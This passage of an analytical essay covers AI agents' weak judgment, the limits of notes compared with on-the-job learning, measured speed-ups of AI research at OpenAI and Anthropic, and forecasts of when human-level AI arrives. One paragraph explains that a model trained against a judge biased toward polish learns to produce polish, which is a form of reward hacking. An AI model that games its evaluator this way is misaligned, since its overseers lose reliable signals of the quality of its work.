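Fable may have lacked the judgment to see that the site was dull, or it may have had the judgment and not used it. To find out which, one could give the same site to Fable in a new session, say that someone else made it, and ask whether it meets the brief. If Fable called it dull, a compulsory review at the end of each job would probably help. If Fable approved, more review would only add expense. The critic agents in Mollick's trial seem to have let the dull site through, which suggests that the judgment was missing. On the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators rejected most deliverables even though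 a second agent had reviewed every one, which suggests the same.

Fable did much better when mistakes showed up at once. Mollick has a small USB keyboard with light-up keys and, as far as he could tell, no public programming instructions. By studying the code of the keyboard's two control apps, Fable learned how to change the key colours and detect joystick movements, and it wrote six playable games on the first try. Anyone can see when a program turns the wrong key red, and another program can often check for it, whereas a tedious web page produces no error message.

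Fable does recognize some of its own limits. When Mollick asked it to start a business that would earn $20,000 in a year, it estimated a 20–40% chance of success, and it asked before sending public records requests to local governments. These are single trials with one judge, so they don't show how often Fable misses its own faults.

### What notes can replace

A model's weights don't normally change while people use it. Anything it learns during a task, including corrections from the user, is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Instructions, files, tool results and the model's own writing all have to fit there. The next session starts without any of it.

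Scaffolds work around this by letting an agent write notes to a file and read them later. This works well for anything that fits into a sentence or two, such as a client's preferred date format or a test that always fails on Mondays. Keeping a record can make a very large difference over short periods. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 jumped when the scaffold preserved its earlier reasoning.

Over a year of work, the hard part for an agent is deciding what to keep. Suppose its context window holds a million tokens (fragments of text, typically a few characters each) and it reads and writes 300,000 in a working day. The window fills early on the fourth day. In a working year of 250 days, the agent processes 75 million tokens. If the scaffold reserves a tenth of the window for notes, notes on the whole year have to be 1/750 the length of the full record. The agent can also keep the full record and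 search it, but it will search only if it suspects the record contains something useful.

A larger context window would ease the problem, but a model can have information in its context without having learned from it. Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style and still made a cluttered chart. An employee in that position gradually learns to sense what the designer would remove, and probably couldn't write it all down for a successor.

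The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel focused on models' inability to learn on the job in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. Patel had spent many hours trying to use language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. They did a passable job from the start, sometimes better than a new employee would, but they didn't improve with practice. Patel argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they work. Patel compared using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom has to leave at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong for the next student to read before trying the piece, but no student learns to play this way, however good the notes become.

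The comparison is persuasive for skills that are hard to describe, but an agent is more like a skilled musician than a beginner, and a skilled musician can do a lot with written notes. How much lasting learning matters therefore depends on how much of a job is specific to one employer and how much is general skill, which the model already has. Patel has since forecast that human-level AI will arrive much earlier than he previously expected, although there is no public sign that agents now learn on the job as people do.

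We can't tell from METR's time horizons how serious the obstacle is, because they compare agents with people who are new to the task, whereas Patel's complaint is about how much an employee improves between the first month and the twelfth. But a newcomer who can finish a five-week project is already valuable to many employers, so as horizons lengthen, less work should require lasting learning.

An alternative to notes is to change the model's weights as the agent works. But training a model on something new tends to damage what it could do before, a long-standing problem called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, try to reduce it by using the model as its own teacher. The model first answers with an expert's demonstration in its context window. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives similar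 answers without the demonstration. In their experiments, models trained this way forgot less than models given ordinary training on the same demonstrations, and one model could add several skills in sequence.

This method moves a lesson out of the context window and into the model's weights, which notes can't do. But a person still has to supply the demonstration and decide that it is worth learning from. An employee does both without help, usually by noticing that something went wrong. The method is also awkward in practice, because an agent that learned one firm's habits this way would need its own version of the weights, while today many customers can share one model.

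### Rewards that a program can check

The usual explanation for all three weaknesses is that developers rely on reinforcement learning, which requires a score for each of the model's attempts. A program can score a proof or a piece of code in seconds, and can do so millions of times, but it can't yet determine whether a research direction was a good choice.

Slow feedback is a problem because training happens in rounds, and each round starts from the model the last one produced. If a skill takes 200 rounds to learn and each round waits one minute for results, the waiting adds up to just over three hours. If the results take a month, it adds up to nearly 17 years, however many computers the developer has.

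Unclear feedback is costly in a different way. Take a judge who picks the better of two answers with probability *q*. When *q* is only slightly above one half, the number of comparisons needed to identify the better answer with a given confidence is roughly proportional to

1 / (2*q* − 1)²

A judge who is right 55% of the time needs four times as many comparisons as one who is right 60% of the time. A judge who is right 51% of the time needs 25 times as many as the one who is right 55% of the time.

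More comparisons help only if the judge's errors are random. If a judge consistently prefers polished work, more comparisons won't correct that preference, and a model trained on them will learn to produce polish. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index had this kind of error, since it passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did.

The explanation fits Mollick's trial well. A model that checks its work is more likely to write a program that passes its tests, so reinforcement learning should make models good at looking for the faults that tests catch, but would do little to make them look for dullness. The explanation may also fit the lack of lasting learning. If a model attempts each training problem from a fresh start, it gets no reward for leaving a note that would help with the next one. Developers could change this by training models on long chains of related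 tasks, so the lack of lasting learning may be the easiest of the three weaknesses to fix through training.

Cooper and colleagues found more direct evidence in 2025 by comparing models on LMCA with extended reasoning turned on and off. Extended reasoning helps greatly in mathematics, but on LMCA it sometimes helped slightly and sometimes hurt. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.1's error rate, weighted by how far apart the experts had placed the two critiques, fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, with margins of error of about 0.02. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the training doesn't generalise to conceptual questions. Models have changed a lot since then, so someone should repeat the comparison on current ones.

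A broader test was inconclusive. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had written that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested hypotheses about which properties of tasks predict where agents are unusually strong, and found little or no support for any of them. The post attributes this mostly to the limits of its method and data, but still treats the result as a moderate reason to doubt that any simple, measurable property of tasks describes the pattern.

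### Whether the skill carries over

Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't settle whether agents' judgment will improve. Training on mathematics and code may produce habits that are useful everywhere, such as considering alternatives and looking for counterexamples. Judgment should then improve too, but later than other abilities. Or the habits may only help with problems that have definite answers, in which case agents will go on disappointing employers until someone finds another way to train them.

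Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people who say AI improves only at verifiable tasks confuse being worse at something with not getting better at it. LMCA scores have risen steadily since 2023, and if that trend continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Progress sped up around the start of 2026 on a benchmark of research taste, in which models design experiments to improve an AI system and score higher if they need less computing to get the same result.

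Todd thinks verifiability is a matter of degree, so the standard techniques still work on tasks that are harder to check, but they take longer. Research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

Todd's evidence is enough to refute the claim that AI isn't improving at judgment at all, and METR's grades for evaluation design also support that conclusion. But the evidence has a selection problem. Plotting a trend requires a way to score the task, so the chart can include only work that is at least somewhat checkable. The research-taste benchmark, for instance, measures taste as an amount of computing, which a developer could train on directly. The idea that harder tasks only take longer holds for delay and random error, but not for consistent bias, which repetition doesn't remove.

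Progress could also come without any skill carrying over, if developers pay experts to rate hard-to-check work and train models on the ratings. That would be slow and expensive. At ten minutes each, the 2,140 ratings in LMCA amount to about 360 hours of expert time, and the dataset is tiny by training standards. The nonprofit Redwood Research built LMCA partly because AI safety work involves many tasks that, as a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog explains, lack practical feedback from experience. If scores rise because developers train on such ratings, each new field will need its own experts.

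A developer could separate these possibilities fairly cleanly by giving a copy of a model further reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone, then comparing it with the original on LMCA and on evaluation design. The tasks would have to be new, and the graders would have to be blind to which model produced each answer. A clear improvement would show that skill carries over from mathematics and code. If several successively larger models showed no improvement, the case for a new method would be much stronger. Comparing already released models is a poor substitute, because a newer model usually has more of every kind of training.

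Outsiders can track whether the gap between AI's performance on easy-to-verify and harder-to-verify tasks stays the same size. Todd thinks AI is "just a couple of years behind" on the harder-to-verify ones. At METR's latest doubling time, a two-year delay means a hundredfold difference in time horizon. If skill carries over with a constant delay, that ratio will still be about 100 in a year. If harder-to-verify work follows the older rate of seven months per doubling, the ratio will be about 300. Even noisy measurements could distinguish these outcomes, but someone would first have to assemble enough judgment tasks to measure a horizon.

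Lasting learning needs a different test, because a more capable model would do better on both the first day and the last, whether or not it learned on the job. Researchers could keep the model's weights fixed, give an agent the same job for a month with ordinary corrections from a manager, and count how often it repeated a mistake after being corrected. Repeating the trial without letting the agent keep notes would show how much the notes contributed.

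## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Time horizons and Epoch's index mostly cover years when people did nearly all AI research. If agents now do a useful share of it, progress may already be faster than the past rates, and the gap will grow as agents improve. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that in some economic models, automated research produces many years of progress in months.

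Suppose, for illustration, that agents are four years short of human-level general competence at the old rate of progress. If progress were steadily twice as fast, they would need two years. If it started twice as fast and its pace then doubled every year, they would need about 15 months. Such a speedup would change the date far more than a factor-of-two error in the human times behind METR's horizons, which moves it by less than four months.

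It is hard to tell which of these is happening, partly because people use "speed-up" for different quantities. A company's programmers could write code ten times as fast as before while its researchers produce twice as much and its models improve 1.4 times as fast.

### From faster code to faster progress

Take a research project of 100 hours, half of it coding and half of it everything else, such as deciding what to try and making sense of the results. AI makes the coding ten times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. The project now takes 50 + 5 = 55 hours, so the researcher is only about 1.8 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*,

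overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

With *f* at one half, the result can't go above 2 however fast the coding becomes, because the other 50 hours remain.

AI capabilities improve by a smaller factor than researchers' productivity, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa (2026) uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is researchers' effective output and *C* is computing power. If *C* stays the same and researchers become 1.8 times as productive, the pace of progress rises by a factor of 1.8^0.55, or about 1.4.

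The 55-hour calculation is too strict in assuming that a project always needs the same mix of code and thought. When code takes less effort to write, people use more of it, for example to run an extra check or try an idea they would have skipped. Kwa accounts for this with the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula from economics, in which research output is code^0.5 × other work^0.5. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the other work stays constant, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

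| | Fixed mix of work | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in coding | 10 times as fast | 8 times as much code |
| Researchers' output | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Pace of progress with the same computing power | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |

Kwa's estimate hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less of their time coding. They can then have produced eight times as much code only if coding became enormously faster, and they have much more time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to produce that much code.

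How much AI speeds up AI research depends a great deal on how valuable the extra code is. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the estimate is very imprecise. Correcting for the extra lines, and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa gets a researcher speed-up of roughly 1.8 to 2.1. People also build things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for watching their agents work. Kwa settles on about 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis. *My picture of the present in AI* gives lower figures for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, 1.4 times the old speed at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times a few months later.

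### Trials with experienced developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that measured how long tasks took rather than counting lines of code. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

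METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The original developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

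METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants held back some tasks. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

If developers leave a few tasks out of a study, it can miss most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take ten hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes twenty hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16%. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the measured saving is zero.

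METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds, and the tools in the trial were a year older than today's. The 2025 slowdown is no longer good evidence that AI fails to help programmers. The trial still gives good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed, because the developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because developers had misjudged their speed before and partly because of the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

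### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI has also measured how often agents complete the work that its researchers give them. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent computing a day. The median in October was $2,400 at list prices.

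OpenAI warns that researchers changed what they delegated over the period, which makes the doubling hard to interpret. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If monitoring rises from 10% to 40% of their work and serving makes up the rest, their overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

Something like this may have happened. *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report from September with the same main title, found that the use of agents for monitoring rose notably between January and August. But it also found that researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate. Success rates rose for tasks of several lengths, so the shift to longer tasks can't be masking a decline, though a change in the type of task could still account for part of the rise.

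For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. This exclusion probably removed many tasks that call for judgment. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This ratio doesn't measure productivity, because agents fail at many tasks and can duplicate one another's work. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Their help with broken research software was easier to see. Attendance fell during 2026 at sessions that several teams held to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements.

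These figures are good evidence that agents have taken over some work that researchers used to do, but OpenAI doesn't expect its overall progress to keep up with them. As agents take over the easy parts, the parts they can't do make up more of each researcher's day.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR has tried to measure the last step, from research to more capable models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it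 saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

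The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's warning about the units of such indices applies here, because "twice as fast" has a definite meaning only if equal steps on the index represent equal amounts of progress. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic may also have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper.

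Someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace, as Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had attributed that jump to human research, in a statement that *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered whether a one-off increase in training compute caused it. The unreleased internal models make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. METR is also confident that training compute didn't grow fast enough to explain the acceleration.

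METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra year and would by itself have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. Kwa's model, which uses the volume of code, gives the same figure. The match is encouraging but partly luck, since either estimate could easily be wrong by a third.

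In interviews, researchers gave different explanations for the speed-up. One said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the earlier calculations show how a 12-fold speed-up for individual staff could produce only a twofold speed-up for the company's models.

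Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help competitors move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, several key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

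Readers can therefore verify that the benchmark data fit anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, but they have to trust METR that the hidden evidence supports a figure near two. Anthropic's own estimates give them some reason to. Brinsa reports that the company's public risk report in August described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version had a central estimate just below two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. METR and Anthropic were working from much the same data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, but it does mean that the company read the data much as METR did.

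The estimate was also higher than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models from mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold.

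The factor of two applies to well-specified tasks, which agents already do best, and this limit matters as much as the number itself for judging the gap between agents and employees. If skill at these tasks carries over to judgment, the gap should close faster than the record suggests. If it doesn't, Anthropic could double its pace on such benchmarks and still have agents that can't design an evaluation METR would use. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

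### Whether computing power will hold it back

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor, though the company says this isn't inevitable. The usual objection to runaway self-improvement is that research needs experiments and experiments need chips, so even a lab with a million AI researchers would be limited by the number of chips it had.

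How much limited computing power matters depends on whether more thought can replace some of the experiments. Under Greenblatt's rule, a lab with ten times the research labour and the same chips would progress about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55), so limited computing power would slow the feedback but never stop it. A stricter assumption is that every advance needs a fixed set of experiments. If waiting for them takes half the time between advances, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace, because the waiting time would remain.

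Labs also keep buying chips. Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year, which under the same rule multiplies the pace by about 1.6 each year. But computing power was already growing before agents were very useful, so the earlier trend already includes much of this effect.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that computing power is already scarce. After the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, the number of chips assigned to them fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if a shortage of chips were limiting their work.

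Forethought points out in reply that AI systems could become much more capable through better software alone, running on existing chips. A more efficient training method reduces the computing power needed for every later experiment. Better research choices save computing power too. If a lab can run 100 large experiments a month and ten of them lead to something, a researcher whose choices made twenty succeed would help as much as doubling the lab's chips. Under Greenblatt's rule, that would multiply the pace by nearly 1.4 (2^0.45).

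This reply is good in principle, but it relies on agents having the judgment to pick the right experiments, which they have shown little of so far. OpenAI's researchers delegate high-level planning less than any other work. An agent with poor judgment can waste computing power instead of saving it, as GPT-6 Astra did when it set the token limit too low in its pilot experiment for Epoch. OpenAI's agents are good at monitoring, though, so they can already make smaller savings by watching a training run overnight and stopping it when something breaks.

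Even with enough chips, ideas may get harder to find. Suppose an improvement in software lets a lab run twice as many agents on the same machines. If the next improvement of that size requires twice as much research, it will take as long as the last one, and progress will be steady. If each one requires less than that, improvements will come faster and faster, and if each requires more, they will slow down.

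*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Anthropic redacted that analysis, among other parts, although outsiders would learn more from it about the computing-power objection than from any of the published figures.

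## How forecasters get from test results to a date

Most published dates for human-level AI come from an argument with four premises:

1. A measured trend, usually METR's time horizon, will continue.
2. Some point on the trend corresponds to the ability in question.
3. Agents that reach that point on tests will be about as good at real work.
4. AI's help with AI research will speed up the trend, or at least offset whatever slows it down.

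Anyone who accepts all four can calculate a date in a few lines of arithmetic. The same arithmetic shows that some mistakes would shift the date by a few months and others by decades.

### How long the trend will last

GPT-6 Astra's horizon in November 2026 was about 40 hours, and the longest tasks in METR's suite take 200 hours. Reaching 200 hours requires a fivefold increase, or about 2.3 doublings (log₂ 5). At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimated, this would take about eight months, in line with METR's own naive extrapolation to July 2027. The interval around the Kinniment estimate, 2.1 to 4.9 months per doubling, gives a range of about five to eleven months.

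A more serious worry is that developers can't repeat what caused the recent growth. Since 2024 they have turned reinforcement learning from a small part of training into a large one. A company can raise its spending on reinforcement learning tenfold when it takes up 1% of the training budget, but not when it takes up half. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt thought slower progress plausible because more reinforcement learning might improve the same underlying model less and less. If the doubling time immediately returned to seven months, agents would need 16 months to reach 200 hours.

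People who allowed for such a slowdown have so far underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits to often placing forecasts in early 2025 halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress then stayed on the new one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, adds that developers have already scaled up training on text, training on human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents, and the computing a model uses while it answers. Finding even one or two more things to scale up could keep progress going. This is a good reply to concerns about a slowdown over the next eight months, but extending it to the 2030s means counting on inventions that nobody has made yet.

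### Which point on the trend

A full-time month is about 167 hours of work and a year about 2,000. Counting from 40 hours in November 2026, the best 50% horizon would reach various lengths at these dates:

| Length of task | Doublings needed | Doubling every 2.1 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 4.9 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.1 | March 2027 | July 2027 | September 2027 | February 2028 |
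| One year | 5.6 | November 2027 | July 2028 | March 2029 | March 2030 |
| Three years | 7.2 | February 2028 | January 2029 | November 2029 | February 2031 |
| Ten years | 9.0 | June 2028 | July 2029 | July 2030 | February 2032 |

Defining human-level competence as three years of work instead of one month makes the forecast date about a year and a half later at the central rate. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds another eight months if an agent's 80% horizon is a fifth as long as its 50% horizon.

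These differences are small compared with the disagreements between forecasters, because on an exponential curve, raising the bar tenfold adds only 3.3 doublings, or one year. The shape of the curve matters far more. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months. Infinitely many doublings would take 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months, so agents would pass every level in the table, and any higher level, by November 2029. If each doubling took 10% longer than the one before, agents would only just have reached the three-year level by then. Over the few doublings that METR can measure, both curves would look almost the same as a plain exponential.

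One reason to expect the doublings to get quicker is that longer projects are easier to divide. Cotra points out that the parts of a one-hour debugging job depend on one another too closely for several people to share it, whereas a month-long software project divides fairly well and a project of several years nearly always does. If long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task by how long a large team would take, which would keep the scale meaningful for longer.

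The harder objection to this step is that no point on the chart corresponds to general competence. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which had been using METR's horizons to forecast when coding would be automated, acknowledged that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough even for that. The horizon also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, agents would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. On METR's more mixed suite, the horizon was a working week. Forecasters can respond by choosing a measure with a clearer endpoint, as the AI Futures Project has since tried to do, but the data for such measures tend to be worse.

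### From tests to work

Naam's ratio of 33 between horizons extrapolated from METR's chart and those on OpenAI's internal research tasks equals about five doublings. If the ratio stays constant and horizons keep doubling at the current rate, agents would do in real work in May 2028 what they did on tests in November 2026. That 18-month delay matters a lot to someone who expects AGI next summer, but very little to the question of whether it will come before 2040.

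But Naam also argues that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A growing ratio would be far more damaging to the forecasts. From the 16-minute horizon that Naam calculates for OpenAI, agents need nearly 13 doublings to reach a year of work at 80% reliability. They would get there around late 2030 if internal horizons doubled every 3.6 months, and in 2034 if they doubled every seven months.

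The best reply is that researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, so a flat success rate can hide real progress. OpenAI could settle this by running its June and October agents on the same sample of internal tasks. METR's more open-ended tasks also help. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed them and wasn't surprised that models fell short, but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

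### Faster research and slower inputs

Agents already help with AI research, so the 3.6-month doubling time includes any speed-up they had provided by 2026. Only a further speed-up would make the forecast date earlier. A forecaster who extrapolates METR's latest trend and then halves the remaining time because AI has doubled the pace of research is counting the same speed-up twice.

Companies can't keep multiplying their chips and staff at the present rate, which pushes forecasts later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the speed in their *AI 2027* scenario. At that speed, the scenario's rapid progress from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in chips and staff, the range moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

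Whether automation outweighs the slowdown depends on how much of the research AI can do at each date, and that depends on how fast the research has gone up to then. Some forecasters build models because a straight line on a chart can't represent this feedback loop.

### The AI Futures Project's model

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast when AI will reach three milestones. An Automated Coder is good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the group's definition of AGI, is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work.

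The forecasters' model tracks effective compute, which combines the chips used in training with the efficiency of the software. A training method that gets the same result from half the chips doubles effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding. This speeds up research, which raises effective compute further. After the Automated Coder milestone, a second stage models research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments. The model has 33 parameters. The forecasters give many of these a range of possible values, and the model runs many simulations with different values drawn from those ranges. The forecasters then adjust the resulting dates using their own judgment.

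The most important input is how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The group first estimated this from horizons, and in August it added two alternatives, based on revenue and coding uplift. For the revenue method, the group guesses what a company with an Automated Coder would earn and uses the past trend, in which the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold with every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

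Coding uplift is programmers' speed with AI divided by their speed without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

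This method has a much clearer endpoint than the horizon method, but its starting point is poorly supported. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the present uplift is 1.04, from METR's trial with developers. Starting there would require nearly nine doublings and move the date to spring 2030. The doubling time is also poorly supported. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. Kokotajlo corrected for an unusually strong model and then lengthened the doubling time further, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. These adjustments are sensible, but they are matters of opinion.

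All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is only mild support for the dates, since the same people chose the inputs for each method and concede they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

The group's dates have moved a long way in both directions since *AI 2027* came out in April 2025:

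| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Passing human level | Mid-2027, with superintelligence by early 2028 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians of late 2029 (Kokotajlo) and early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
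| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The dates in the first row, from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, describe the course of events that the writers considered most likely. The most likely date can be earlier than the median, because AI could arrive decades later than that but not decades earlier. So the first two rows differ partly because they give different kinds of forecast.

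The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the April move. Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time of horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. On a plain exponential with a four-month doubling time, that cut brings the date forward by six months, more than a third of the change in Kokotajlo's median. No measurement could show whether the one-year requirement is right.

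In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute the November revision, which was larger, mainly to METR's assessment of Anthropic. They take METR's figures to mean that AI by itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group.

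They therefore discarded every simulated history that didn't match METR's estimate. Among the rest, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Requiring the histories to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well made the dates later. Simpler methods gave a spread of dates:

| What the forecasters extended | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, at its recent rate of improvement | July or September 2027 |
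| Uplift gained per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
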